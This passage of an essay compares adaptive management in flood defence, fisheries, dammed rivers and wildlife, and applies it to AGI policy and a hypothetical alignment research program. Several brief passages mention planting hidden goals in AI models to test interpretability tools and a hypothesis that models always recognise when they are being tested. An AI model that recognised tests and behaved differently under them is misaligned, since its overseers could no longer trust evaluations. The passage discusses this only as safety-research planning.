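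The current schedule allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. On that schedule, the agency would have to choose between 2020 and 2030 for a replacement due between 2050 and 2060. It could presumably build faster if it had to, but even with movable deadlines it would need enough warning to meet them. The reported cost has also risen. The engineering institution IET, citing the Financial Times, puts a new barrier at £20 billion or more. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* had estimated £16.2 billion for the entire plan from 2023 to 2100, although the two figures may use different prices.

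Adaptive management in the strict sense would not have suited this problem. London will replace its barrier once, so there is no series of similar decisions to learn from, and no experiment can show how fast the sea will rise. The agency can only monitor the sea level and prepare. An alignment program is better off, because it can run the planted-goal test on every new AI model.

### Applications to AI strategy

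*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), applies some of this thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people across many fields. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive fit the definition of deep uncertainty well. In early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts had a median of 2047 for a similar milestone. Rewording a question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. People in the same organization, with similar training and the same data, often reached very different conclusions.

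Sarma and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to stop arguing over the date and prepare for a range of futures. They separate investments that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, from policies that suit only a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements, for instance, make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if it is not. Anyone who adopts a policy that depends on a timeline should state which timeline they are assuming and plan to revisit that assumption.

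These categories are useful, but Sarma and colleagues did not test the supposedly robust investments against a set of simulated futures. They also concede that if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as some heads of AI companies predict, many of the preparations may not be ready in time. In robust decision making, that counts as a condition under which the plan fails, and it calls for a different plan, or at least a faster one. They warn that annual assessments would be too slow in that case, and the Thames plan's five-year checks would be even slower.

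Their advice on triggers is harder to follow. They want policymakers to set explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Yet they caution against treating these indicators as "trip wires" for automatic responses, partly because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. These positions are compatible if crossing a threshold obliges people to meet and reconsider but does not dictate what they decide. However, the history is weak evidence against firmer commitments, since policy may have stayed the same because nobody had agreed beforehand what to do when a milestone was reached.

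The review mentions assumption-based planning only as a possible supplement to existing methods. A series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, goes further and proposes simulating AI governance with the full set of computational tools. The series outlines how to build the models but has no results from them. Nobody seems to have published a complete application, with thousands of simulated futures and a description of those in which a given AI policy fails. So far AI strategists have gained a vocabulary and some lists of indicators from these methods, much less than London has.

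### Do these methods only hide the probabilities?

A planner who refuses to state probabilities still has to decide which futures to include, and that choice can determine the plan. Suppose someone adds a hypothesis H3, under which reading internals works perfectly and behavioral tests are worthless because AI models always recognize when they are being tested. Line A would yield 100 and line B nothing. The split with the smallest possible regret now puts about 14 people on A instead of 11, even though nobody has said whether H3 is likely.

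Adding an option can have an equally odd effect. If the program must put everyone on one line in the earlier example with H1 and H2, line A has the smaller maximum regret, 40 against 50 for line B. Adding a line C that yields 10 under H1 and 100 under H2 raises A's maximum regret to 80 and leaves B's at 50, while C's is 90. Leaders who minimize maximum regret should then switch from A to B because of an option they will not take.

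Simulating thousands of futures makes it harder to rig the list, and skeptics can add any they think are missing, but the results still depend on which futures are included. The 37.5% failure rate in the earlier example is not a probability, since it would change if the leaders considered a wider range of payoffs for line B. The better defense is to use the simulations to find which disagreements would change the decision. Researchers whose estimates of H1 run from 0.5 to 0.9 can all support line A, so they don't need to keep arguing about the exact figure. If their estimates fall on both sides of 4/9, they at least know that their disagreement about H1 affects the choice.

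The other common complaint is that hedging spreads effort too thin. Sarma and colleagues make a version of this complaint about public policy, pointing out that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. In the alignment program, someone who puts 0.9 on H1 expects the 5/9 split to yield 18 less than putting everyone on A, and someone who puts 0.1 on H1 expects it to yield 17 less than putting everyone on B. Both would therefore see the split as a serious waste. The loss would be greater if research needs a critical mass. If a line of research achieves nothing with fewer than 12 people, a split of 11 and 9 produces nothing, whichever hypothesis is true.

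However, a hedge can be small or temporary. The Environment Agency is securing land for several barriers, which costs far less than building them. A program that needs 12 people on a line to make progress could put 18 on one and leave two to run tests on the other. Where splitting the staff does work, most of the regret comes from continuing the split. A fixed 5/9 split produces a total regret of 222 over ten years. If a test in the first year shows which hypothesis is true, and everyone then moves to the better line, the total is 22.

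## What did adaptive management achieve in fisheries?

Walters and Hilborn wanted managers to act on their sockeye calculations by reducing fishing across the whole Fraser River so that more salmon would spawn. Biologists at Canada's fisheries department proposed a cheaper test that would change the number of spawners at one or a few sites and leave most of the fishery alone.

According to Walters, he and Hilborn replied that this pilot would be misleading, because only very large runs might push fish into the river's empty spawning streams. Pink salmon in the same river had already recolonized lost streams after a landslide early in the twentieth century nearly eliminated them from the upper Fraser. Observers saw a few thousand in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river, a recovery that a short pilot in the 1950s would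 have mostly missed.

In the late 1980s, more than ten years after the proposal, Canada began letting more sockeye spawn as part of a plan to rebuild the runs. Because there is no second Fraser River for comparison, it is hard to tell the effect of the extra spawners from that of a good or bad period in the ocean.

The alignment program could make the pilot's mistake by testing line A's tools only on small AI models. H1 is about future models, and the tools might work on small ones whichever hypothesis is true.

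### The North West Shelf

The clearest success was off the tropical northwest coast of Australia. Taiwanese trawlers began dragging nets along the seabed there in 1972. *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (Sainsbury, 1991) reports that the total weight of fish on the shelf stayed about the same between 1962 and 1983, but the mix of species changed. Emperors and snappers, which Australian fishers could sell, fell from 40–60% of the total to about 10%. Threadfin bream and lizardfish, which had little value in Australia, rose from about 10% to 25%.

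Sainsbury wrote four models that could each account for the change:

1. Each group of fish responded to fishing on its own, and emperors and snappers simply reproduced too slowly to keep up.
2. Emperors and snappers had been holding back the other two groups, which multiplied once trawlers removed them.
3. Bream and lizardfish were holding back the emperors and snappers.
4. The nets had torn up the sponges and soft corals that emperors and snappers live among.

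Some evidence supported the fourth model. In more than 8,000 seabed photographs from 1983, emperors appeared in 2.1% of those that showed large sponges or corals and in 0.3% of the rest. But past catches could not show which model was right, so Sainsbury gave all four equal weight.

The alternative to trawling was an Australian fishery that used baited traps, which do little damage to the seabed. Sainsbury calculated each policy's long-term value to Australia, in millions of Australian dollars, if the trap fishery grew.

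| Long-term policy | If model 1, 2 or 3 is true | If model 4 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Continue foreign trawling | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate trap fishing | 54–85 | 71–74 |
| Intensive trap fishing | 27–33 | 137–149 |

Moderate trapping was the best policy under models 1, 2 and 3, so managers had nothing to gain from learning which of the three was true. It was only worth paying to find out whether model 4 was true. It was also unclear whether a trap fishery could grow in such a remote region, and Sainsbury put the chance at one half.

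With that chance included, switching to moderate trapping immediately had an expected value of 35.4 million. Surveying the fish for five years while trawling continued, and then choosing, was worth only slightly more, at 35.6 million, because more data from a trawled seabed would do little to show whether model 4 was true. The best plan, worth 40.6 million, was to divide the shelf. Trawling would continue on one half, while the other half would have two years without fishing and three years of trapping before managers chose a policy for the whole area. Experiments shorter than about five years too often supported the wrong model, and those longer than about 15 years cost more than the extra certainty was worth.

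State officials liked the plan, but federal officials were at first content with things as they were. The two governments nevertheless closed part of the shelf to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another part in 1987, which left three areas under different regimes. Sainsbury acknowledges that adaptive management was never the official policy and that the governments also had other reasons for the closures. Fish increased in the closed areas, and in 1988 Australian trawlers moved in to catch them. The plan had not anticipated this, and managers had to restrict those boats as well.

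By 1991 the closures had distinguished between the hypotheses and earned more than expected, according to *Design of operational management strategies for achieving fishery ecosystem objectives* (Sainsbury, Punt and Smith, 2000). The evidence favored the habitat model, and managers kept a system of open and closed areas. For *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (2021), Keesing, Althaus and colleagues returned to 100 sites in 2017. They estimate that seabed life had recovered to within a few percent of its level before trawling, and in most places they found more of the fish that depend on it.

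Fish increased significantly in one area that boats still trawled fairly heavily, but not in another that had been closed since 1998. Keesing and colleagues think the closed area never had much good habitat, while the trawled one contained the best fishing grounds. Sainsbury's calculation had assumed that the two halves of the shelf were alike. Because there were only a few large areas, and the ones to close were not chosen at random, differences between places could easily be mistaken for effects of trawling.

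Conditions were also unusually favorable. The foreign fleet paid Australia only about half a million dollars a year and had other places to fish. The fish were fairly short-lived, so they would respond quickly. Sainsbury doubts that closures on this scale would be feasible or justifiable in many other fisheries.

### The Great Barrier Reef

The other large Australian experiment was better designed but ran into more difficulties. Managers of the Great Barrier Reef marine park had closed some reefs to fishing without knowing how much good this did. *Design of a Large Scale Experiment for Measuring Effects of Fishing* (Walters and Sainsbury, 1990) proposed monitoring at least eight clusters of five reefs each, spread along the coast, for ten years or more. Half of the clusters would be near trawling grounds. Within each cluster, managers would close some reefs to hook-and-line fishing and have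 others fished hard. The design was meant to have a 90% chance of detecting a change of at least 50% in the number of fish, at a cost of A$0.71–2.1 million a year.

This proposal also included a pilot. The Fraser pilot was supposed to replace the experiment, but this one was meant to check the design's assumptions. If tagged fish turned out to move freely from reef to reef, the experiment would need units larger than single reefs.

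The organizers separated the trawling study from the line-fishing study because of limited money and practical difficulties. The line-fishing study ended up with four clusters of six reefs. In the treatments that *Adaptive Management in the GBR* (Davies, 2013) describes, managers would open some long-closed reefs to fishing and then close them again. They would also encourage a burst of extra fishing on some reefs that were already open, and then close those too.

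Walters reports that environmental groups bitterly opposed the plan. They wanted more reefs closed and argued that computer models could estimate the effects of fishing. Because the park's zones are part of federal law, the treatments needed approval from Parliament after full public consultation. The organizers won approval by involving fishers, conservation groups and both levels of government in the final design, and by agreeing that a second round would depend on an independent review of the first. Davies says the plan was extremely controversial at the time and would be practically impossible now.

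Cyclone Justin, the largest the reef had experienced until then, hit during the first round and affected the fish so much that nobody could see the effect of the treatments. The reviewers recommended going ahead with the second round, partly because the first had produced such poor estimates. In the second round, fish numbers changed sharply on the newly opened reefs and only weakly on those with extra fishing.

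Mapstone, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef*, found that coral trout and red throat emperor, the two main target species, were more abundant, larger and older on reefs closed to fishing. The difference was close to zero around Lizard Island in the north and several-fold in the south. This comparison alone could not rule out that the closed reefs had always been richer, but the experiment made that much less likely, because fishing reduced stocks on newly opened reefs to about the level of those on the open reefs around them. Evidence of effects on other fish was patchy. Later surveys, reported in Science News' *No-fishing scheme in Great Barrier Reef succeeds with valuable fishes*, also found that closures helped coral trout and did little for other species.

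The environmental groups were right that the experiment would harm protected reefs, but wrong that models could have replaced it, because there were no records of fish numbers from before the closures to test a model against.

### Pacific halibut

Some questions should not be tested by experiment. Biologists have argued since the 1940s about whether fishing or natural conditions cause the rises and falls of Pacific halibut. A cautious manager reduces fishing when the stock declines, so if the stock then recovers, either lighter fishing or natural conditions could explain it.

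Heavy fishing during a decline would show which of the two explanations was right, but the stock could collapse if fishing was the cause. Walters cites a 1990 study of this option by Ana Parma and Richard Deriso as a case where the objection to experimenting was sound, though he thinks most such objections are excuses for delay. The halibut managers could still choose a sensible catch without knowing which explanation was right, if their method for setting it worked tolerably under both.

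### Testing a rule before using it

Management strategy evaluation is a way to find such a policy. It tests a complete decision-making procedure in simulation before anyone applies it to real fish. Sainsbury and colleagues trace the method both to adaptive management and to work by the International Whaling Commission in the 1980s.

The people involved first state their objectives in measurable terms, such as a low chance that the stock falls below a fifth of its unfished size. Analysts then build several simulated fisheries, one for each serious hypothesis about how the real fishery works. Next they write out the full strategy: what data to collect, how to analyze them, what formula turns the result into a catch limit (the "harvest control rule"), and how closely fishers are likely to comply.

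The computer runs the strategy in each simulated fishery for decades. Each year the simulation produces data with realistic errors, the rule sets a catch from those data alone, and the catch changes the fish population that produces the next year's data. The analysts know the true state of the simulated stock, so they can see when errors in the data lead the rule to set the wrong catch. The Whaling Commission learned from such simulations that its old method of setting limits failed largely because the estimates it used were too poor, which nobody could see by studying the estimates alone.

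The rule that survives can be very simple. The United States calculates how many marine mammals fishing boats may accidentally kill each year as:

Limit = 0.5 × N × R × F

N is a deliberately low estimate of the population, R is the fastest rate at which it could grow, and F is a safety factor between 0.1 and 1. For a whale population with N = 10,000, the default values of 0.04 for R and 0.5 for F give a limit of 100. Analysts chose the defaults by simulating populations with biased counts, unreliable reports of deaths and long gaps between surveys. They required that a healthy population still be healthy after 20 years and that a badly depleted one recover within 100 years.

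The alignment program could test a staffing rule in the same way. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and all 20 researchers start on line A. At the end of every year, they plant ten hidden goals in a new AI model. The tools find each one with probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2. A result is bad if the tools find five or fewer. One rule moves everyone to line B for good after a single bad result, and another does so after two in a row. The table shows the average payoff lost under each rule between the second year and the tenth, compared with having everyone on the better line.

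| Rule | Loss if H1 is true | Loss if H2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Move after one bad result | 68 | 0.3 |
| Move after two bad results in a row | 2 | 41 |

The first rule is less safe than its yearly error rate suggests. Under H1, a bad result has only a 3% chance of occurring in any one year, but the chance of at least one false alarm over ten annual tests is 28%. The second rule is better if the probability of H1 is above about 0.38. A third rule, which lets people return to line A after good results, might be better than both, and the researchers could find out before moving anyone.

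On the Great Barrier Reef, Mapstone and colleagues followed their experiment with an evaluation of this kind, simulating nearly 4,000 reef populations of coral trout. Fishers, conservation groups and officials set the objectives and helped choose the options, which combined three levels of fishing with three levels of closure. In the simulations, reducing fishing was the most effective way to improve catches for those who remained in the fishery, and adding closures was the most effective way to increase the total spawning stock. The analysts left the choice to the groups that had set the objectives. Queensland then surprised the analysts by adopting catch quotas, a kind of control they had not simulated.

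### Southern bluefin tuna

The southern bluefin tuna fishery is the best-known one managed by a pre-tested rule. Several countries catch this very valuable fish under an international commission. The commission chose its first rule in 2005, but reviews the next year indicated that boats had been catching far more than they reported. The commission shelved the rule because the simulations used to test it had relied on false data.

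By 2011 the spawning stock was roughly 5% of its original size. That year the commission adopted a new rule, the Bali Procedure, which set catch limits from longline catch rates and an aerial survey of young fish. The analysts had tuned it to give a 70% chance of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its original size by 2035. It normally set limits for three years at a time and could change them by at most 3,000 tonnes in one step.

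The stock reached about 20% of its original level in the commission's 2020 assessment, 15 years early, and 23% in the 2023 assessment. The annual catch limit rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 tonnes for 2024 to 2026. The recovery can't all be credited to the rule, because the commission had already cut the limit by a fifth in 2009 and tightened its checks on catches, and there is no second stock for comparison. The stock is also still far below its original level.

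The commission also agreed on when to stop following the rule. Its scientists check every year for exceptional circumstances, which are events or observations outside the range of the simulations, such as a survey result lower than any simulated fishery produced, large unreported catches, or the loss of a data source. If they find one, they judge how serious it is and advise the commission whether to keep the limit, adjust it or revise the rule. When the aerial survey ended, the commission developed a new rule, the Cape Town Procedure, and adopted it in 2019. It uses genetic tagging to count young fish and aims to bring the stock to 30% of its original size by 2035.

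A clause like this could become an excuse to ignore any unwelcome result. Tying it to the simulations reduces that risk, because a low catch limit doesn't count as exceptional if the simulations often produced one. The alignment program could suspend its staffing rule if a developer withdrew access to its models' internals, but not merely because line A's researchers disliked a result that the rule had allowed for.

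### Why the rules lasted

Only seven of the 25 planning exercises that Walters had taken part in by 1997 led to large experiments. The need for commitment cannot fully explain why so few did, because a harvest rule also commits people to act before they know the outcome.

Much of the difference comes from who bears the losses. An experiment takes fish or income from people now in return for information that will mostly help others later, while a harvest rule doesn't require anyone to give up catch for the sake of learning. The North West Shelf closures fit this explanation, because most of the immediate losses fell on a foreign fleet.

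A rule also lets people keep disagreeing about biology. The commission that manages Antarctic krill, which whales, seals and penguins eat, judged models of the food web too uncertain to use. According to Sainsbury and colleagues, it chose to keep krill at 75% of their unfished level, halfway between the unfished level and the level that usually gives the largest catch. The commission could then test rules against that target without knowing how much krill each predator needs.

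Davies adds that management agencies avoid risk, and that an adaptive experiment requires them to admit that their current approach may be wrong. Admitting this about a simulation is easier. Negotiating the rule in advance also helps, because countries argue about a formula before they know what limit it will produce, and the cap on changes protects each of them from a sudden large cut.

However, the tuna rule has only been tested under easy conditions. Its limits never fell between 2012 and 2026, so member countries have not yet had to accept a cut.

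Rules like these also teach managers less. Most are passive, and if a rule works tolerably under both explanations of the halibut's ups and downs, managers might never learn which is true. Analysts know a rule is robust only in the situations they thought to simulate, as the first tuna rule showed. The simulations need good data, and the experiment on the Great Barrier Reef improved the estimates that went into them. Davies welcomes simulation as a way to compare policies without the risk and expense of trying them, but not as a substitute for monitoring data from well-designed experiments.

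## What did adaptive management achieve on rivers?

A dam operator can change a river's flow within hours and repeat the change the next year, so a dammed river should be easier to experiment on than an open fishery. The United States has run flow experiments since the 1990s at Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, just upstream of the Grand Canyon. Scientists there have learned a good deal about when managers should act, but in recent years managers have often decided not to act at those times.

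### Glen Canyon Dam

Since workers finished the dam in 1963, its reservoir, Lake Powell, has trapped most of the Colorado River's sand. The U.S. Geological Survey (2026) puts the sand supply below the dam at less than 5% of its former level. Without new sand, the river wears away its sandbars, where rafters camp and young fish find sheltered water. Wind also carries sand from the bars onto archaeological sites, which helps preserve the sites.

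The Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992 requires the Secretary of the Interior to operate Glen Canyon Dam in a way that protects the national park, and to monitor the effects. The Bureau of Reclamation, an agency of the Interior Department, runs the dam. Its *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program* explains that a 1995 environmental study proposed meeting these requirements through adaptive management. An Adaptive Management Work Group has advised the secretary since 1997. Its members come from federal and state agencies, Native American tribes, electricity distributors, and environmental and recreation groups. A technical work group handles the details, a science center does the research and monitoring, and an independent panel reviews the science.

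The program's best-known experiment is the controlled flood. For two to four days, operators release about 40,000 cubic feet of water per second, roughly a third of it through bypass pipes. The flood lifts sand from the riverbed and drops it along the banks, above the normal waterline. The reservoir still releases the same amount of water over the year, but the dam produces less electricity because the water in the bypass pipes doesn't pass through the turbines.

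The first flood, in 1996, showed that the planners had misjudged the sand supply. A later review by the U.S. Geological Survey (2026) notes that managers had not timed the flood to follow a delivery of sand from the tributaries, and that there was less sand than the 1995 study had assumed. Records of sediment movement then showed that tributary sand did not build up from year to year when dam releases were moderate or high. Managers therefore had to hold a flood soon after new sand arrived and could not save the sand for a convenient time.

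Interior has used a sediment trigger based on this reasoning since 2012. Storms wash sand into the Colorado from the Paria River, which joins it about 15 miles below the dam. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan*, a fall flood becomes possible if enough Paria sand arrives after July 1. A technical team then considers the likely effects on fish, electricity, archaeological sites and other concerns. Senior officials make a recommendation, and Interior decides whether to release the flood.

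From 2012 to 2018, Interior usually held a flood when there was enough sand. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Flow Experiments* (2024), there was enough in six of those seven autumns, and Interior held five floods.

### Floods that did not happen

From 2021 to 2025 there was enough sand in four of the five autumns, and Interior held no fall floods at all.

| Season | Outcome | Main reasons |
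|---|---|---|
| Fall 2021 | Declined | Low reservoir, cost in lost electricity |
| Fall 2022 | Not held | Low reservoir |
| Spring 2023 | Held for three days | Plenty of sand, favorable water conditions |
| Fall 2024 | Deferred to spring | Overlap with another experiment, dam inspection, interest in testing a spring flood |
| Spring 2025 | Not held | Construction at a backwater downstream |
| Fall 2025 | Not held | Government shutdown |

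The Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program's *A 2021 Fall HFE* reproduces the official reasoning behind the Interior Department's decision to cancel a high-flow experiment (HFE), a planned flood, in 2021. Scientists predicted that a 60-hour flood would immediately make the sandbars about 30% larger and leave them 20% larger the following April. It would also have temporarily lowered Lake Powell by about two feet, while Interior was releasing water from smaller reservoirs upstream to raise it by three feet. The fund that collects the dam's electricity revenue would have lost between $1.3 million and $3 million. All seven states that share the river opposed the flood, while the federal agencies responsible for parks, wildlife, geology and tribal affairs supported it or did not object. Interior can cancel a flood that would have "unacceptable adverse impacts," and its officials judge which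 impacts are unacceptable.

Tribes, environmental groups and recreation groups wrote to protest. They did not necessarily disagree with the decision, but they had no seats on the team that made the recommendation, and they feared that the fund's poor finances would become a permanent reason to refuse. They also pointed out that the periods for counting sand made spring floods almost impossible.

Interior did fix the last problem. The flood of April 2023 built sandbars at least as well as the fall floods had, and in 2024 Interior began counting sand over a full year, so that sand from summer storms could supply a flood the next spring. But the new rule also made floods easier to postpone. In fall 2024 the technical team preferred to wait, although its modeling predicted that a fall flood would build about 27% more sandbar than a spring flood. The senior officials promised to plan as if there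 would be a spring flood. In spring the team recommended against one because contractors were reshaping a backwater, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2025).

The flood planned for fall 2025 shrank before Interior dropped it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2025) shows a mid-September draft for 40,000 cubic feet per second over 22 hours, which fell to 33,000 over 27 hours when two of the dam's generating units went out of service. Then Congress failed to pass a budget, and much of the government shut down for 43 days. The Bureau attributes the recommendation against the flood largely to this lapse in appropriations, which restricted staff and the ability to monitor the results. Being unable to monitor the results is a good reason to cancel an experiment, but the flood was also supposed to maintain the beaches, which would have gained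 sand even without monitoring.

In spring 2026 the technical team considered a smaller, 12-hour flood, which had mixed support. Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reports that the administration decided against releasing water for ecological and recreational benefit, although conditions had met the thresholds.

Interior has held fewer floods than expected under the 2016 plan. Modeling for the plan predicted spring floods in 26% of years, which implies two or three from 2017 to 2025, and Interior held one. That gap alone shows little, because a 26% chance each spring would produce one flood or none in nine years about 28% of the time. The fall gap is much harder to explain by chance. Planners expected fall floods in about three years out of four, or six or seven over the same period, and Interior held only one, in 2018. Dry weather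 explains part of the shortfall, since only five of those autumns had enough sand, but Interior decided against a flood in four of those five.

According to a meeting summary from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), individual floods generally benefit the beaches, but the sand high on the banks is declining overall because floods are infrequent and erosion continues.

### Cold water against an invasive fish

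The program's other trigger is a river temperature. Smallmouth bass, which eat young native fish, live in the warm surface water of Lake Powell. As drought lowered the lake, that layer sank toward the turbine intakes, and bass began to pass through the dam. The river below was now warm enough for them to breed, and they spawned there in 2022. The main worry is for the humpback chub, a threatened native fish that has recovered well in the Grand Canyon.

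In 2024 operators began mixing in colder water from outlets about 100 feet below the turbine intakes. The trigger is three consecutive days on which the river averages more than 15.5°C (60°F) at a chosen point downstream. As with the floods, the cold water produces no electricity, so utilities have to buy power elsewhere. The Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026) gives these details:

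| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point used for the temperature trigger | 76 miles below the dam | 45 miles | 30 miles |
| Dates | July 9 to November 18 | August to October 20 | June to October 20 |
| Cost | $19 million | $6.5 million | $24–25 million |
| Young bass found that year | None confirmed | None confirmed | n/a |

The 2025 release was a sensible adaptation. Managers shortened it and protected less of the river, which cut the cost by about two-thirds. Biologists caught 254 bass in 2024 and 51 in 2025, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), although the shutdown canceled some monitoring trips.

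*Response of Smallmouth Bass and Other Species to Cool Mix* (Yackulic and Deemer, 2026) uses a model to estimate, preliminarily, that the bass population would have doubled in 2024 without the cold water. The cold water probably slowed the chub's growth, but not enough to affect their numbers. The 2025 results are harder to interpret because biologists were also removing bass, and contractors had opened up the backwater where the bass bred.

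Most of the technical team wanted another release in 2026. In February, Wayne Pullan, the Bureau of Reclamation's regional director, warned against skipping a year of releases because nobody had studied what would happen. On August 6 he announced that there would be no release. Krystal 93's *Officials will not release cool water from a Colorado River reservoir* (2026) reports that the river below the dam was by then at about 69°F and had regularly exceeded the threshold for more than a month.

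The reasons concerned electricity. The Arizona Daily Star reports that Lake Powell had dropped to a record low and was at risk of falling too low for the dam to generate any power. One federal estimate put the cost of another release at up to $40 million. Utilities had asked Interior to refuse, arguing that their customers were paying the whole cost of protecting the fish. In March Pullan had also worried about how it would look if the dam stopped producing power in the same year the agency chose to bypass its turbines. Instead of another release, Pullan promised more fishing to remove bass and more changes to backwaters.

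The refusal may be reasonable, since chub numbers were high and one missed year might do little harm. But the Bureau of Reclamation itself says that if bass become established, efforts to control them will probably fail, so managers may not be able to repeat this trial. If monitoring is good enough, a year of removals without cold water might at least show how much each measure contributed to the earlier results.

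More research on the bass would not have settled the argument, since people mainly disagreed about how much electricity was worth giving up to protect the chub. Neither trigger resolved that disagreement. At Glen Canyon, reaching the trigger level allows officials to consider acting but does not require them to act.

### Bridge River

In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro diverts water from the Bridge River, a tributary of the Fraser, to generate electricity. For decades it normally released no water from Terzaghi Dam, leaving about four kilometers of channel below the dam dry. Farther down, groundwater and small streams fed a shallow river that still held many young salmon. In August 2000, after years of dispute over the fish, the utility began releasing an average of three cubic meters per second.

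Experts disagreed about how much different flows would benefit the fish. In a 2004 paper, Lee Failing, Graham Horn and Paul Higgins described how a committee that included the utility, government agencies and First Nations compared several possible experiments. Experts gave probabilities for the effects of different flows, and the committee discussed the value of learning alongside that of fish and electricity. It chose to try a series of flows before settling on a permanent one.

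*Test of an environmental flow release in a British Columbia river: does more water mean more fish?* (Bradford, Higgins and colleagues, 2011) reports that the total number of young salmon and trout rose at the first flow level, but most of the increase came from the stretch that had been dry. Where the river already had water, adding more made no clear difference to the total. The biologists had counted fish for several years before the release, so they could compare the same reaches before and after. But they had no matching river without a release, so other changes in those years could have hidden a modest effect.

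BC Hydro doubled the average release in 2011, as the committee had planned, and later monitoring found no matching increase in young salmon. So more water meant more fish mainly where there had been no water before. This finding was useful because every extra cubic meter released reduced the electricity the utility could generate. The experiment changed how the utility ran the dam, but it is less clear that the results have settled the permanent flow. From 2016, safety problems at another dam upstream forced the utility to send far larger summer flows down the river, which interrupted the planned comparison.

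### The Platte River

A program on the central Platte River in Nebraska began in 2007 under an agreement among the Interior Department, Colorado, Nebraska and Wyoming. The parties wrote their disagreement into the program's plan. The program had to provide habitat for whooping cranes, which roost in wide, open channels, and for least terns and piping plovers, which nest on bare sand. Upstream dams and diversions had reduced the river's floods, and plants had taken over much of the channel.

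Under one proposed strategy, managers would release 5,000 to 8,000 cubic feet of water per second for three days in two years out of three. These releases, along with added sediment and some clearing, were supposed to build sandbars and keep plants from returning. The alternative was to build nesting areas and clear the channel with machinery. The choice affected more than the birds, because farmers and cities wanted the same water.

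The program never made a full release of the planned size, partly because the channel upstream, near the city of North Platte, could not safely carry enough water. Natural floods provided the test instead, because in several years after 2010 the river ran higher and for longer than it would have under the planned releases.

Jason Farnsworth and colleagues published the main results. Their 2017 paper in *Ecology and Evolution* compared when the birds nest with when the river rises. Plovers start most of their nests in May and terns in early June, but the river typically rises in mid-June, so in many years it floods the nests. The researchers suggested that the birds had persisted in the region by also nesting away from the river, for example at sand and gravel pits. A 2018 paper in *Heliyon* found that high flows widened the channel, but that making good roosting habitat for cranes took much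 larger and longer floods than the plan called for. Plowing the channel and spraying herbicide worked in all but the driest years.

These papers conclude that the planned releases would not be enough, although larger floods did clear the channel. In response, the committee that governs the program shifted its work for terns and plovers to nesting sites away from the river and continued to clear the channel by machine for cranes.

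Several of the researchers worked for the organization that runs the program, and their conclusion suited water users, who would otherwise have faced demands to give up more water. Outside reviewers and published data offer some protection against bias. A stronger test would be whether the program acts as readily on a result that water users dislike.

### The Columbia and the Missouri

In 1980 Congress created a council of four northwestern states to plan the region's electricity supply and restore the Columbia basin's salmon, which hydroelectric dams had helped to deplete. The council adopted adaptive management in the mid-1980s, when Kai Lee was a member. In a 1999 appraisal, Lee concluded that adaptive management had been more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems. Lee argued that people in a dispute should first agree on which questions an experiment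 should answer, and observed that they usually had not.

In the 1990s, a project called PATH brought together scientists from federal, state and tribal agencies and the power industry to try to agree on the questions about salmon in the Snake River, the Columbia's largest tributary. Government barges carried many young salmon past the dams, but scientists disagreed about how many of these fish later died because of the trip. PATH wrote out the rival hypotheses and calculated the salmon's prospects under each. Under most of the assumptions, removing the earthen sections of four dams would help the salmon more than increased barging. In 2000 the federal government chose to keep the dams and rely on other measures, such as improving habitat. PATH, which ended the same year, had helped identify what the parties disagreed about but had no power over the dams.

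In the 2000s, the Army Corps of Engineers released small spring pulses of water from a dam on the Missouri River, partly to encourage the endangered pallid sturgeon to spawn. In 2011, an independent panel advised that the pulses did not appear to be achieving this and recommended a new analysis of what was limiting the fish. This led to a 2018 plan based on explicit hypotheses about why so few young sturgeon survive. The Corps changed its approach only after several years of pulses, and the new hypotheses will take a long time to test because sturgeon mature slowly.

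### Why some findings changed decisions

The amount of data does not explain the difference between these programs. Glen Canyon has a dedicated science center and decades of measurements, while the Platte program rejected its main flow hypothesis after less than ten years of observations.

Cost explains more. The Platte result freed water users from a demand, but acting on the Columbia analysis would have meant giving up four dams. At Glen Canyon, electricity customers have to pay again every warm summer. Still, the cold-water releases of 2024 and 2025 went ahead even though they cost $25.5 million. Low cost was also not enough to guarantee a flood such as the small one proposed for 2026, which the Bureau of Reclamation estimated would cost at most about $1.1 million.

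Who made the decisions, and when, also mattered. On Bridge River the parties agreed on the sequence of flows in advance, so supporters did not have to win the argument again every season. On the Platte, the governments and water users whose money and water were at stake sat on the committee that made the decision. They had also been paying for the mechanical methods, so they could turn to those when the flow hypothesis failed. The alignment program would have a similar fallback if it kept line B staffed while testing H1. At Glen Canyon, Interior decides each time whether to release a flood, and many of the groups that most want floods can only advise it.

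Five rivers are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Glen Canyon also faced a historic drought, and a firmer agreement might not have survived it. Even Bridge River's schedule was not kept when another dam became unsafe.

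## What did adaptive management achieve in wildlife conservation?

Every year since 1995, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to decide how long Americans may hunt ducks and how many each hunter may shoot. Fred Johnson, who spent years working on the program, and Pine rank it among the most sophisticated and longest-running in the world. Adaptive management needs a decision that recurs, and this one comes up every autumn. But the agency has nearly always made the same choice, which has limited what it could learn.

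### Four models of the mallard

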